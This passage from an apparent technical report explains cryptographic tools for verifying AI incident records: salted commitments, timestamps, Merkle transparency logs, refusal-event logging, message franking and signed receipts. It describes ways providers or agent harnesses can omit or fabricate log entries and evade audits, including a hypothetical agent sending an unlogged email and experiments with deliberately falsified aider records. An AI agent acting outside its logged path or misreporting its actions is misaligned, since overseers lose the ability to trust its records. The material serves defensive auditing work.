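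In their other scheme, the document's hash selects several clients at random, and each of them signs the time. If 10% of clients are dishonest and the hash selects 20 of them, a forger would need about 10^20 attempts to get only dishonest clients. This requires a large network of clients who answer promptly. For an AI incident, tokens from two unrelated services are probably enough.

The provider needs to renew timestamps that it keeps for a long time. Haber and Stornetta point out that breaking a hash function would cast doubt on every earlier timestamp that relied on it. The provider can prevent this by having the old certificate stamped under a newer system before the old system fails. The US standards agency NIST still approves SHA-256, so renewal is a sensible precaution for long-lived records, such as the five-year incident files under the EU Code of Practice.

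### Proving the time or model version without showing the answer

Six months later, the regulator asks which model produced the answer. The provider sends the model-version field and its salt. The regulator then:

- joins the salt to the field, hashes them, and looks for the result in the list of commitments;
- checks the provider's signature on the list;
- checks that the timestamp covers that signed list, and reads the date.

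If all three checks succeed, the provider committed to that model version no later than the date on the token. The prompt and the output remain hidden because the provider has not opened their commitments. The provider can reveal the time of the exchange in the same way. A regulator investigating whether a filter was working might need only the classifier result and the time.

The regulator can see how many fields the list has, which may reveal a conversation's length when each message has its own field. Fett and colleagues let the issuer add decoy digests to disguise the real number.

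This establishes that the provider named the model version six months ago and has not changed that claim since, but not that the version is correct. If the provider learns in the fourth month that one of its models is under suspicion, it can't quietly substitute another model's name.

### What remains once the content is gone

The provider in the invented case plans to keep an encrypted transcript for a year. If it accidentally destroyed the decryption key in the fourth month, it would still have the commitments, salts, signature and timestamp, but it could no longer read the conversation.

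If nobody else has the text, the commitment to the output shows only that the provider had fixed some record by the date of the timestamp. It doesn't show that the record was a transcript, because the timestamping service doesn't examine what it signs and would have accepted 64 random characters. In Haber and Stornetta's scheme, the document is an essential part of the evidence, so a client who can't produce it has no valid timestamp.

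Here the user still has a copy, so what the regulator can learn depends on whether the salt has survived too.

| What survives alongside the commitment | What the regulator can check |
|---|---|
| The text and the salt | Whether the text is exactly what the provider fixed |
| The text only | Nothing about the text, because the regulator can't recompute the commitment |
| The salt only | Nothing yet, but it could test a copy that turns up later |
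| Neither | Only that the provider fixed some record by that date |

The regulator puts the user's text into the fixed byte format, adds the salt from the provider, and computes the hash. A program on an isolated computer can do this without displaying the text, so nobody at the regulator has to read it. If the hash matches the recorded digest, the user's copy is identical to the text the provider hashed six months earlier, so the provider can hardly dismiss it as a forgery.

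A mismatch is much weaker evidence. The user may have edited the text, but the browser may also have changed the quotation marks or dropped some formatting when the user copied it. Or the provider may have committed to something other than what appeared on the screen. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a mismatch as proof that the user is lying. The provider could prevent most accidental mismatches by offering each conversation as a download in the fixed format.

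CSAM has no such fallback because the user may not lawfully keep a copy. Any comparison would have to take place at the clearinghouse or with the police.

#### Destroying the salt

If the provider destroys every copy of the salt, nobody can test either a guess or a genuine copy against the commitment. This is a reasonable way to finish deleting a private conversation that nobody disputes. In a reported incident, however, it prevents anyone from checking the user's evidence, and a provider that wanted this result could claim to have lost the 32-byte file containing the salt.

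Anyone who has the text can check a plain digest by hashing it. Salting protects privacy because later checks also require the salt, so the provider shouldn't be the only one who holds it. The provider could give the user the salts for the prompt and the output in a signed receipt issued at the time of the exchange. The salts would reveal nothing new to the user, who already knows both texts.

The regulator could hold a second copy of the output's salt. It couldn't use the salt to reconstruct a long hazardous answer, because such an answer is practically impossible to guess. The prompt's salt needs more care, because a regulator that held it could test a billion likely questions as easily as any other attacker.

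### Images that someone has resized or edited

An exact digest is a poor way to recognize an image that has circulated online. If a user crops the image or saves it in another format, the digest no longer matches.

A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint computed from an image's visual features, such as its pattern of light and dark areas. Similar images produce similar fingerprints, so software can declare a match when the distance between two fingerprints is below a chosen threshold. Systems such as PhotoDNA use this approach to find copies of known abuse images.

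Perceptual matching can give two different images similar fingerprints, and it may fail to match a heavily edited copy to its original. A looser threshold catches more edited copies but also produces more false matches. So a perceptual match is a good reason for an authorized person to compare the two images, but it doesn't prove that they are the same file.

Balan and colleagues describe a provenance standard called C2PA, which links an image to a record of its origin in two ways. Its "hard bindings" are cryptographic hashes that detect any alteration. Its "soft bindings" are fingerprints or invisible watermarks that can still identify the image after changes that break the hard binding. An incident record for an image should contain both a cryptographic hash and a fingerprint, so that a verifier can confirm an exact copy with the hash and find an altered one with the fingerprint.

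Fingerprints are harder to keep confidential. Salting and hashing a fingerprint would make it useless for finding similar images, because similar images would no longer have similar values. An unsalted fingerprint contains some information about what the image looks like, so the provider should restrict access to it and publish only the salted commitment.

### How the record can mislead

A genuine transcript can fail the check if someone re-encodes it. Suppose the provider moves its archive to a new database, which silently reorders the fields and replaces the line breaks. Every word is intact, yet none of the old digests match. To a regulator, this looks the same as tampering. The provider can avoid the problem by keeping the exact bytes it hashed and repeating the check after any migration.

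Delay is a more serious problem because the provider can edit the transcript at any time before it commits. If it waits until it files a report, which in California can be 15 days after discovery, it has had that long to make changes. The resulting commitment will be valid and protect the edited version from then on.

A provider can also commit to a false record immediately. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* warns that a compromised logging system could suppress the real message and commit to a harmless substitute. It suggests protecting signing keys in hardware, dividing duties among staff, and having the logging system independently monitored, which make substitution harder but not impossible.

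*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a related failure in audits of AI models. An attacker who knew the auditor's test data in advance could tailor training data to it and, without breaking the cryptography, obtain cryptographic proof that a model was more than 99% accurate on the test. The model was less than 30% accurate on new examples from the same source. Audits of models differ from incident reports, but in both the company supplies the input, and cryptography can't correct misleading input.

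The best defence against delay and selective editing is to routinely record a digest of every conversation, before anyone knows which ones will matter. Haber and Stornetta described business documents as "tamper-unpredictable" when nobody has the motive or knowledge to alter them until long after their creation. If a company timestamps every document on the day it is created, it will be too late to edit one by the time it turns out to be incriminating.

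The storage requirement is small. A provider with a million conversations a day, each with five fields, would generate 160 megabytes of commitments and 160 megabytes of salts daily. It would need only one timestamp a day if it followed Haber and Stornetta's suggestion to add each document's hash to a daily log and stamp only the log. The provider would then have less than a day to alter any one conversation. Routine commitments can't stop a provider that has rigged its logging system in advance, but they make it much harder to alter a single embarrassing transcript afterwards.

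A provider could also prepare for a dispute by committing to two versions of the same exchange, one accurate and one sanitized. Each commitment is binding, but the provider could later open whichever one is more convenient. The timestamping service wouldn't expose this, because its tokens don't identify the requester and it has no reason to compare them.

The regulator needs to receive the commitments early to close this gap. A provider could attach the signed list and timestamps to its incident report without disclosing any of the answer. In the invented case, the provider includes them in its original report, so the regulator already has the list when it asks for evidence six months later, and the provider can't substitute a different one.

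## Keeping a log that shows when entries are missing

A provider that is supposed to record a digest of every conversation could leave one out. Every digest the regulator received would still match its transcript, so checking them would not reveal the omission. To detect a missing record, a verifier needs a value that fixes the whole set of entries at a given time, and a rule about which entries the set should contain.

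### How a Merkle tree works

A Merkle tree condenses any number of digests into one. The operator of the log takes the digests in order, joins each neighbouring pair end to end and hashes it, which halves the number of values. It repeats this until a single value remains, called the root. For a log of eight entries with digests d1 to d8, the steps are:

- h12 = *H*(d1 || d2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78
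- h1234 = *H*(h12 || h34), and likewise h5678
- root = *H*(h1234 || h5678)

Changing, removing or reordering any entry changes the root, so an operator who has published the root can't tamper with the entries beneath it without making the root differ from the published one.

The operator can also use an inclusion proof to show that one entry is in the log without showing the others. For entry 3, it supplies the three hashes d4, h12 and h5678. The verifier hashes entry 3 to get d3, then joins d3 to d4 and hashes the pair to get h34. It combines h34 with h12 in the same way to get h1234, then combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the published root, entry 3 is in the log.

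Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Proving one record in a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, and the other records stay private. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports 448-byte proofs from a working log of AI agents' actions with 10,000 entries. Each proof is 14 hashes long, as expected for a log with between 2^13 and 2^14 entries.

A simpler design is the hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. It also exposes later edits, but a verifier would have to check every entry between the oldest and newest of those 1,048,576 records to connect the two. That would require more than 33 megabytes of hashes.

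Neither structure helps if only the operator holds the root. Zhang concedes that someone with full control of the machine could stop the logging program, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. The rebuilt tree would be valid, so only an earlier root held by someone else would expose the change.

### Consistency proofs and split logs

A log's root changes with every new entry, so a regulator who saved the root in January can't check for missing entries just by comparing it with the root in July. A consistency proof shows that the January log is the beginning of the July log.

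Suppose the eight-entry log had only its first four entries in January. Its root was then h1234, which is also the hash of the left half of the July tree. The operator supplies h5678, and the regulator joins it to the saved root, hashes the pair and should get the July root. If the operator had removed entry 2 after January, it could not find a value to supply that would produce the July root. Logs whose sizes aren't powers of two need a few more hashes, but the proof stays short.

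A dishonest operator can get around this by keeping two logs, one without the embarrassing entry to show the regulator and one with it to show the user. Each log has valid inclusion and consistency proofs, so the regulator and the user can discover the deception only by comparing roots. If the operator signs every root, two different signed roots for the same log size prove that it cheated.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, split a log of 10,000 simulated agent actions into two versions at ten different points. Hash chains and Merkle trees detected none of the splits, because both versions were internally valid. The researchers detected all ten by comparing the second version with roots they had already published from the first.

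The best-known use of these structures is Certificate Transparency. A web browser uses a certificate to check that it has reached the genuine site. Certificate Transparency records these certificates in public append-only logs, where site owners can look for any that should not have been issued. Zhang says it now protects billions of certificates. Its designers saw the danger of split logs and wanted browsers and other clients to exchange signed roots, but *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) explains that they left the method for later work. Other researchers have since proposed that independent witnesses sign each root before anyone accepts it, so that the operator would have to corrupt the witnesses as well as its own log. A regulator and a user who only want to settle one incident need only send each other the roots they hold.

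The SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) architecture, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published as RFC 9943 in June 2026, provides a general framework for logs of this kind. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) describes the relevant parts. An issuer, such as an AI provider, signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the log contains the statement. The service may check that the required fields are present, that the time is plausible and that the issuer has permission to submit, but it does not check whether the statement is true.

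### A rule for which entries must exist

A transparency log preserves whatever the provider submits, but the verifier also has to know what the provider should have submitted. Kamimura proposes a rule for AI systems that decide whether to fulfil or refuse a request. Kamimura's motivating example is the Grok image incident of January 2026, when outsiders could not check whether the provider's safeguards had refused any requests.

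The proposal has little standing so far. It is an individual Internet-Draft (version 04, dated 24 October 2026), which anyone can submit, and the IETF has not endorsed it. The draft was written for the VeritasChain Standards Organization, which promotes the scheme.

When a request arrives, the system logs an ATTEMPT before any safety check begins. The entry holds a time, a unique identifier, the type of input and a hash of the prompt, but not the prompt itself. It can also name the model and carry a session identifier that links the requests in one conversation. Once the system has dealt with the request, it must log exactly one outcome that points back to the ATTEMPT:

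- DENY if it refused;
- GENERATE if it produced content, optionally with a hash of the output;
- ERROR if it failed for some other reason.

Under this rule, the system logs an ATTEMPT before the safety check runs, so anyone can detect a missing outcome by counting attempts and outcomes. If the system logged a request only after the check, the provcould leave out requests that the check had handled badly.

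Suppose a small log covers ten requests, and the provider wants to hide one hazardous answer.

| Log | ATTEMPT | DENY | GENERATE | ERROR | Total outcomes | Balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 10 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 | Yes |
| The provider omits the GENERATE entry | 10 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 | No |
| The provider removes the matching ATTEMPT too | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 | Yes |

In the second row, the verifier matches identifiers and finds the ATTEMPT with no outcome. The request could still be in progress or waiting for a human reviewer, so Kamimura suggests that operators document how long outcomes normally take. After six months, an unfinished request is no longer a plausible explanation.

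The verifier has to match the entries one by one, because the totals can be equal even when an outcome is missing. If one ATTEMPT had no outcome and another had two, the log would still contain ten of each.

The third row is the more serious problem. Removing an ATTEMPT together with its outcome leaves the count balanced, as Kamimura acknowledges, and a verifier can detect the removal only with a separate commitment to the whole set of entries, which the Merkle tree provides. If the provider had already registered both entries, removing them would change the root, and the consistency proof from any saved root that covered them would fail. To avoid detection, the provider would have to drop the pair before registering it.

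The longer a provider waits to register its entries, therefore, the more it can hide. Kamimura suggests registering entries daily for voluntary use, within minutes for regulated systems, and within seconds where the stakes are highest. With daily registration, a provider could notice a hazardous answer in the afternoon and drop both entries before registering the rest that evening. If it registers each ATTEMPT before the model starts to answer, it can no longer drop that entry unnoticed when the answer turns out to be hazardous.

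#### Limits of the draft

If a system bypasses the log entirely, a verifier has no entries to count. Version 04 is clearer about this limit than its predecessor, which said that logging attempts first "prevents" selective logging. Version 04 says only that a verifier can detect an unfinished attempt among those the provider registered. The scheme also offers no protection if the provider and the transparency service collude. Transparency services don't enforce the count, so someone else has to perform it.

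Kamimura knows of no external implementations. VeritasChain has published its own proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft. No regulator, court or auditor has yet accepted evidence in this format.

The prompt hash is another weakness, because an attacker could guess the prompt behind it. The draft mentions this risk and lists access controls, rate limits and time-limited retention as defences, but not a salt. Rate limits do nothing against an attacker who already has a copy of the entries, and time-limited retention is hard to reconcile with an append-only log. A provider that adopted the scheme would do better to log a salted commitment to the prompt.

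The draft also says that the original prompt must not be stored, which presumably applies only to the log. A provider that applied the rule to all its systems would delete the transcript that an expert might later need to read.

### Why a signed log is not enough

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes a log's integrity, which means that nobody has altered the recorded entries, from its completeness, which means that every relevant event has an entry. Vendors often present a signed, tamper-evident log as a complete audit trail, which Zhao argues confuses the two. Financial auditors already test them separately. To find missing entries, they start from an outside source, such as a bank's confirmation, and trace it into the company's books.

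Zhao illustrates the difference with an invented firm whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's log is signed and hash-chained, every check succeeds, and it lists three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway keeps its own record, which shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth email outside the logged path, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The log can't show which of these happened, and without the gateway's record nobody would have noticed the discrepancy.

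Two different histories can produce the same log. In one, an agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it sends the same two and then a third without approval, which its log omits. A verifier who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so "every email had approval" would be wrong in the second. Signatures don't help, because they cover the same entries in both histories, and neither does an outsider's checkpoint of those entries.

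The proof implies that a single authenticated entry in a provider's own log can establish that something happened, but the log can't establish that nothing else did, however many entries it contains. A provider that reports a hazardous answer may well add that it was an isolated case. The regulator could confirm the reported answer from the log but would need evidence from elsewhere to accept that it was isolated.

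#### The 28-case experiment

Zhao invented the example for teaching, and the proof uses a simplified model in which outside records are always accurate. For evidence from running systems, Zhao cites an experiment in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026). *Hearsay* studies harnesses, the programs that run AI agents, pass messages between the model and its tools, and record what happened.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, a coding assistant, and then made aider write false records while it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because aider computed it over the false record.

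The researchers also kept a ledger, outside the harness's control, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. They compared it with the harness's own record to find omissions (entries only in the ledger) and fabrications (entries only in the harness's record). The comparison exposed all 28 cases.

This was their easiest test, since they knew in advance what was false. In a harder one, they fixed the comparison rules before collecting the records and used a model from a different company. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarm about fabrication in 84 unaltered records. The results depend heavily on such rules. In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. Once the researchers had added all their exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself, it flagged only one unaltered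 record.

Records can also lose entries without malice. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software, the records were missing replies rejected for this reason or one other. The records looked complete, and only the outside ledger exposed the gaps.

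Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues showed 115 altered records to twenty people, with three people reading each record. Most of the three noticed the alteration in only 37% of the records. One AI model judged 7 of 14 records with a missing reply to be unfaithful, but it also judged 5 of 13 faithful records to be unfaithful, so it did only slightly better than chance.

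#### Who could keep the second record?

In these experiments, the harness was under suspicion, and the researchers who ran the ledger were honest. For one set of runs, they also checked the ledger against the model company's stored copies of 708 calls, and the two matched byte for byte. The log in the invented case is weaker evidence, because a single company runs the model, the chat service and the log. A second log run by another team at the same company would catch software faults but would not satisfy a regulator who suspects the company itself.

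The provider in the invented case registers each request and outcome with a transparency service that another organization runs. The regulator saves the log's root when the incident report arrives. Six months later, the provider supplies the ATTEMPT and GENERATE entries for the hazardous answer, each with an inclusion proof against the saved root. These proofs show that both entries were in the log when the report arrived. A consistency proof from the saved root to the current one shows that nobody has since removed or changed any entry the log held then.

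The session identifier helps the regulator detect selective disclosure. If the provider hands over two messages from a conversation of forty, the regulator can use the identifier to find the ATTEMPT entries for the other thirty-eight. But if the provider never logged those requests, the log has no visible gap.

The user can check for missing entries if the provider issues a signed receipt for each message when it is sent. A receipt with no matching log entry would prove that the provider left something out. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* suggests giving logged events consecutive sequence numbers. If receipts were numbered this way, the user would need to keep only the last one, because a receipt numbered 40 shows that the log should contain 39 earlier messages.

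Most users will never check whether the log includes their entries. If each has a 1% chance of checking, a provider that drops 300 entries has a 95% chance of being caught by at least one user (1 − 0.99^300), but a provider that drops a single entry has a 99% chance of going unnoticed. The check works much better for reported incidents, because a user who kept a copy of the answer has a strong reason to look for its entry.

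### Three recorders for AI agents

Engineers have started building such logs for AI agents, whose tool use makes the record longer and more complicated than a chat transcript.

Agent Flight Recorder, a system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, logs each action in an entry that covers what the model proposed, which rules checked it, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed. It leaves out the model's reasoning text, partly for privacy and partly because model companies may forbid customers to log it. The recorder can encrypt the contents and keep only hashes and basic details in the log. Each entry has its own key, so the operator can open three of 1,000 entries for an auditor without opening the rest. Every 100 entries, the recorder computes a Merkle root, chains it to the previous one and publishes it on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single organization controls.

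The layers catch different kinds of tampering. With a hash chain alone, the system detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions. It missed those at the last entry because no later entry stores its hash. Adding the Merkle tree allowed the system to detect them there too.

NovaFabric packages a whole agent run into one signed, timestamped file and enters it in a Merkle log. Independent witnesses sign the log's roots. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* describes an unbuilt design that would publish a separate digest for each high-impact event, such as a data transfer, and group routine messages into periodic batches. Batching saves money but works poorly for the invented case, because a hazardous answer looks like a routine message until someone notices what it contains.

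| Design | Measured cost | Treatment of missing events |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues | About 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging | Completeness is an explicit non-goal |
| NovaFabric, by Seyedkazemi Ardebili | 76 kilobytes per run; any slowdown was too small to separate from normal variation | Compares each run with a list of expected kinds of evidence |
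| *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* | None reported | Would check for expected events where an independent source defines them |

The two sets of measurements aren't directly comparable. Bindschaedler and colleagues timed the writing of single entries, mostly from simulated workloads. Seyedkazemi Ardebili timed entire runs, in which the model's computation took most of the time. The average slowdown in those runs was 3.2%, with a margin of error from −10.5% to +16.9%. Still, neither set gives a provider much reason to call logging too slow.

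Publishing the roots can also be cheap, depending on where the provider does it. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that it would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. A provider that logged two events for each of a million exchanges a day would pay about $46 a day at the lower price and store about one gigabyte. Blockchain fees fluctuate, so these costs are only a guide.

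A provider and its regulator may not need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a transparency log or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler when the parties can agree on one beforehand. Public blockchains make more sense for disputes between organizations that never agreed on whom to trust.

Showing that a log is complete is harder. In Agent Flight Recorder, a missing batch breaks the chain of roots, but an event that never reached the recorder leaves no trace. Seyedkazemi Ardebili tried to measure completeness by listing in advance the kinds of evidence that each of ten test scenarios should produce. On average, NovaFabric's files contained 65% of them. The missing 35% includes kinds of evidence that NovaFabric cannot record yet, so it is not the share of events lost. NovaFabric captured every expected model call, but the count came from NovaFabric itself.

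The lists exposed a fault that the signatures could not have revealed. In an earlier version, the records of network calls, file changes and human approvals were empty in every real run, but the software reported no error and would have signed and timestamped the files as usual. In a later test, a NovaFabric server that started with no tables in its database confirmed 41,774 uploads as successful but wrote none of them to the database. A provider should therefore check the inclusion proof in each receipt when it arrives, since a confirmation alone may refer to an entry that does not exist.

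## Showing that the model produced the reported output

A screenshot of a chatbot's answer is easy to fake, so a provider can plausibly deny a genuine one. In the invented case, the provider admits that an exchange took place but could still claim that the user made the answer look worse than it was.

A company can honestly deny that its model produced an output that a user sincerely reported, because the user may have reached a different model without knowing it. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) cites an audit of unofficial services that claim to give access to well-known models. The auditors identified 17 such services in 187 research papers, and 45.83% of the connections they tested failed a check of the model's identity.

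### Message franking in encrypted chat

Encrypted chat services faced a similar problem earlier. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message, so the company that carries it can't read it. If Bob reports an abusive message from Alice, the company has no readable copy to compare with his, and he could have made the message up.

Facebook addressed this problem with message franking, which lets the company vouch for a message without reading it. An abstract for a Facebook talk at the University of Oxford compares it to the franking of physical mail. Facebook's *Messenger Secret Conversations Technical Whitepaper* (2016) describes the steps, which use HMAC-SHA256 to compute a hash, called a tag, from a message and a secret key. Only someone with the key can compute or check the tag.

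1. **Alice's app commits to the message.** It generates a random 256-bit key and uses it to compute a tag from the message. It puts the key inside the encrypted message, where only Bob can read it, and sends the tag to Facebook alongside.
2. **Facebook stamps the tag.** It adds the sender, the recipient and the time, and computes a second tag over all of this with a key that only Facebook holds. It forwards the message and both tags to Bob.
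3. **Bob's app checks Alice's tag.** It decrypts the message, finds the random key and recomputes the tag. If the tag is wrong, the app discards the message without displaying it.
4. **Bob reports the message.** He sends Facebook the text, the random key, Facebook's tag, and the sender, recipient and time. Facebook recomputes Alice's tag from the text and then checks its own.

If the checks succeed, the text is what Alice's device sent. Facebook doesn't need to store the message or either tag, since Bob's phone holds them, but it does need its own key. Facebook changes this key periodically, so a service that accepted reports after six months would have to keep the old keys.

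*Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) describes the two properties that franking needs. The recipient must not be able to report a message that the sender never sent, and the sender must not be able to send a message that the recipient can't report.

#### The images that Bob could not report

Alice could evade the reporting system by sending an image. Franking a large file was slow, so Facebook encrypted images with a faster method, AES-GCM. Facebook franked only a short message containing the file's identifier, its decryption key, and a digest of the encrypted file.

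AES-GCM doesn't guarantee that an encrypted file has only one possible content. In *Fast Message Franking* (2018), Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues built a single encrypted file that decrypted to a picture of a salamander with one key and a picture of a kitten with another. The salamander stood in for an abusive image.

In their attack, Alice uploads the file once and sends Bob two messages. The first contains the key for the kitten and the second contains the key for the abusive image, so Bob sees both pictures. When he reports the conversation, both messages pass every cryptographic check. But Facebook's software finds the same file identifier twice, treats the second image as a duplicate, and puts only the kitten in the report, so the reviewer never sees the abusive image.

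The attack required little computing power. Dodis and colleagues spent about three hours on an ordinary quad-core processor finding a suitable starting value, which they could reuse for other pictures, and about 45 seconds building the file. Facebook paid them a bounty and changed how its servers handled duplicates. They considered this fix incomplete because the apps still used AES-GCM, and a later software change could make the attack possible again.

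Facebook's servers treated the digest of an encrypted file as if it identified one picture. An AI provider that committed only to an encrypted transcript could have the same problem, because it might later produce a second key that decrypts the file to something harmless. The provider should therefore commit to the readable text.

### Signed receipts for AI answers

A provider could use a similar method to let users prove what a chatbot told them. Facebook designed franking for messages between people, with the company as a third party, whereas a chatbot's provider both sends the answer and delivers it.

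The provider can't simply copy Facebook's tag, because only Facebook can check it. Facebook designed the tag this way so that nobody outside the company could prove what Alice wrote. If an AI provider issued such a tag, the regulator would have to ask the provider whether it was genuine. A digital signature avoids this because the regulator can check it with the provider's public key.

The procedure would be:

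- The provider commits separately to the prompt and the answer, using a new salt for each. It signs the two commitments together with the time, the model version and the message's number in the conversation.
- It sends the user the answer, the salts and the signed list, which together serve as a receipt.
- It deletes the text on its normal schedule.
- In a dispute, the user gives the regulator the answer, its salt and the signed list. The regulator recomputes the commitment and checks the signature.

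If the commitment and signature are both valid, the provider signed exactly that answer and can call the user's copy a forgery only by claiming that somebody stole its signing key. The user stores the receipt, which takes up a few hundred bytes. In the invented case, the provider should still keep its encrypted copy of the reported exchange, because the user might lose theirs. Receipts are more useful for conversations the provider has no reason to keep, since a user can still prove what happened if one later turns out to matter.

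#### AEX, a published design

Guan's AEX is a closely similar published design. It adds a signed object to each response from a model's API, linking the response to the customer's request, so that the customer can tell if an intermediary has changed either. Guan built a prototype and tested it locally. AEX is designed to secure an API, and Guan doesn't propose that providers delete transcripts and rely on receipts in incident investigations. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) also treats provider signatures as a defence against silent tampering.

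AEX covers answers that stop partway, which a simple receipt does not. Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces as they generate it, and a filter may stop a hazardous answer halfway, leaving the user without a final signature. In AEX, the provider hashes the pieces into a chain, so that changing their content, order or number changes the final value. The provider can also sign checkpoints along the way, and a user whose answer stopped early could use the last one to prove what had arrived by that point.

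Intermediaries sometimes have good reasons to change an answer, such as removing a customer's name. Guan lets trusted intermediaries sign a statement linking the original answer to the changed one. A verifier can check that the chain of statements is unbroken, but not that each change was reasonable.

The user's software needs to check every receipt on arrival. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could attach a broken signature whenever its filter flagged an answer, and the user would discover this only during the dispute. Facebook's app makes the equivalent check for Bob, but a chatbot's app normally comes from the provider under suspicion, so an independent program, such as a browser extension, would be safer. AEX also lets a customer require a signature, and a service that can't supply one should then return an error.

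#### Privacy and missing context

Anyone who stole a user's receipts and chat history could publish the private conversation with proof that it was genuine. *Asymmetric Message Franking* (Tyagi, Grubbs and colleagues, 2019) addresses a version of this problem for chat services that hide users' identities from the platform. It combines accountability with deniability and is related to designated-verifier signatures, which convince only a chosen party. A provider could in principle issue receipts that convinced only the regulator, but journalists could not then check them.

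Separate salts let the user reveal the answer while keeping the prompt private. But the user could also use them to hide a long effort to get round the safeguards. Namavari and Ristenpart address the same problem in encrypted chat. In their design, the platform counts the messages that each of two people has sent and received, and authenticates the current counts with every message. It needs to store only four numbers per conversation. When someone reports a selection of messages, the counts show their order and how many are missing. The message number in a chatbot receipt would serve the same purpose.

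Even with a receipt, the regulator relies on the provider to say which model version produced an answer. Guan says that AEX does not establish which weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) produced the answer, or whether the provider added hidden instructions. A provider could sign a genuine answer and falsely attribute it to a model it was about to retire. To test the attribution, the regulator needs evidence about the computation that produced the answer.

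### Running the model again

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. A starting number called the seed determines the program's random choices. A verifier who runs the same weights with the same prompt, settings and seed should in theory get the same output.

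In practice, the answers can differ because computers round numbers. A machine that kept three significant digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it added from left to right, since each 0.4 would be rounded away. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. Graphics processors perform many additions in parallel, and their order can vary from run to run. The differences are tiny, but one may change which token the program picks, and all the text after it can then change too.

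The verifier can avoid this by feeding the reported answer into the model token by token. At each position, it computes the model's probabilities for the next token, given the text so far, and checks which token the seed would have selected. A mismatch at one position then doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. The verifier can also process the whole answer at once because it already knows every token. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the TOPLOC method uses this shortcut to reduce the cost of re-running a public model.

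A forged answer would be very unlikely to pass. Suppose, for illustration, that each token in a forged text has a 60% chance of matching the token sampled with the seed. The chance that 500 tokens all match is 0.6^500, or about 10^−111. A verifier can therefore allow a few mismatches from rounding and still reject a forgery.

Guo and colleagues measured how much rounding changes a model's token probabilities. They compared ordinary runs with a high-precision reference run using the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets with no overlap. They repeated the comparison after switching to lower-precision arithmetic and after substituting a smaller model. The table gives the share of token choices with a distance above 0.1.

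| Model that the provider claims to run | Ordinary run | Lower-precision run | Smaller model substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.017% | 1.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 0.17% | 4.8% | 28% |

Rounding noise is easy to distinguish from a different model over many answers, but a single answer gives much weaker evidence. Guo and colleagues chose thresholds to keep false alarms below an estimated one in 100,000. With those thresholds, they detected between 42% and 99% of individual answers from a substituted model, depending on the model and the type of question, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of answers from a lower-precision run. If a single disputed answer passes the test, a regulator therefore can't conclude that the provider used exactly the configuration it named.

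Re-running the model also does not show that the exchange took place. A provider with the weights could invent a polite prompt, generate a harmless answer and present the pair as the real transcript, and the re-run would match. To rule this out, the regulator needs commitments to the prompt and seed made at the time of the exchange, and a commitment to the weights made when the provider deployed the model.

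#### Deleting the answer but keeping the recipe

A provider that deletes a hazardous answer but keeps the prompt, seed, settings and weights has in effect kept the answer, because it can generate it again. Rounding differences might change some of the wording, but the new version could be just as dangerous.

Destroying the seed gives limited protection, because the model might give a similar answer to the same prompt with another seed, especially if the prompt was a reliable jailbreak. The provider should therefore store a prompt that produces hazardous answers as carefully as the answers themselves. A regulator could estimate how often the model answers this way by trying a hundred seeds, but each successful attempt would create another hazardous text.

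Re-running an image model to verify a report of CSAM would create the illegal image again, so nobody without legal authority should attempt it. A provider that has to destroy such an image should also destroy the prompt and seed, unless the law requires it to preserve them or hand them over.

The weights take up more space than the rest of the recipe. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. This is modest for one model, but the provider has to keep every version whose output users might dispute, and software that can still run it. If the weights are secret, the provider must also let the verifier use them without taking a copy.

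### Committed scores and random audits

Guo and colleagues' system, IMMACULATE, records what a later re-run will need while the model is still answering. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. For every answer, its servers record the scores behind each token choice and send the user a commitment to them. An auditor poses as an ordinary user, asks questions, and reveals its identity only after receiving the answers. The provider must then prove that the recorded scores are close to those the committed weights would give.

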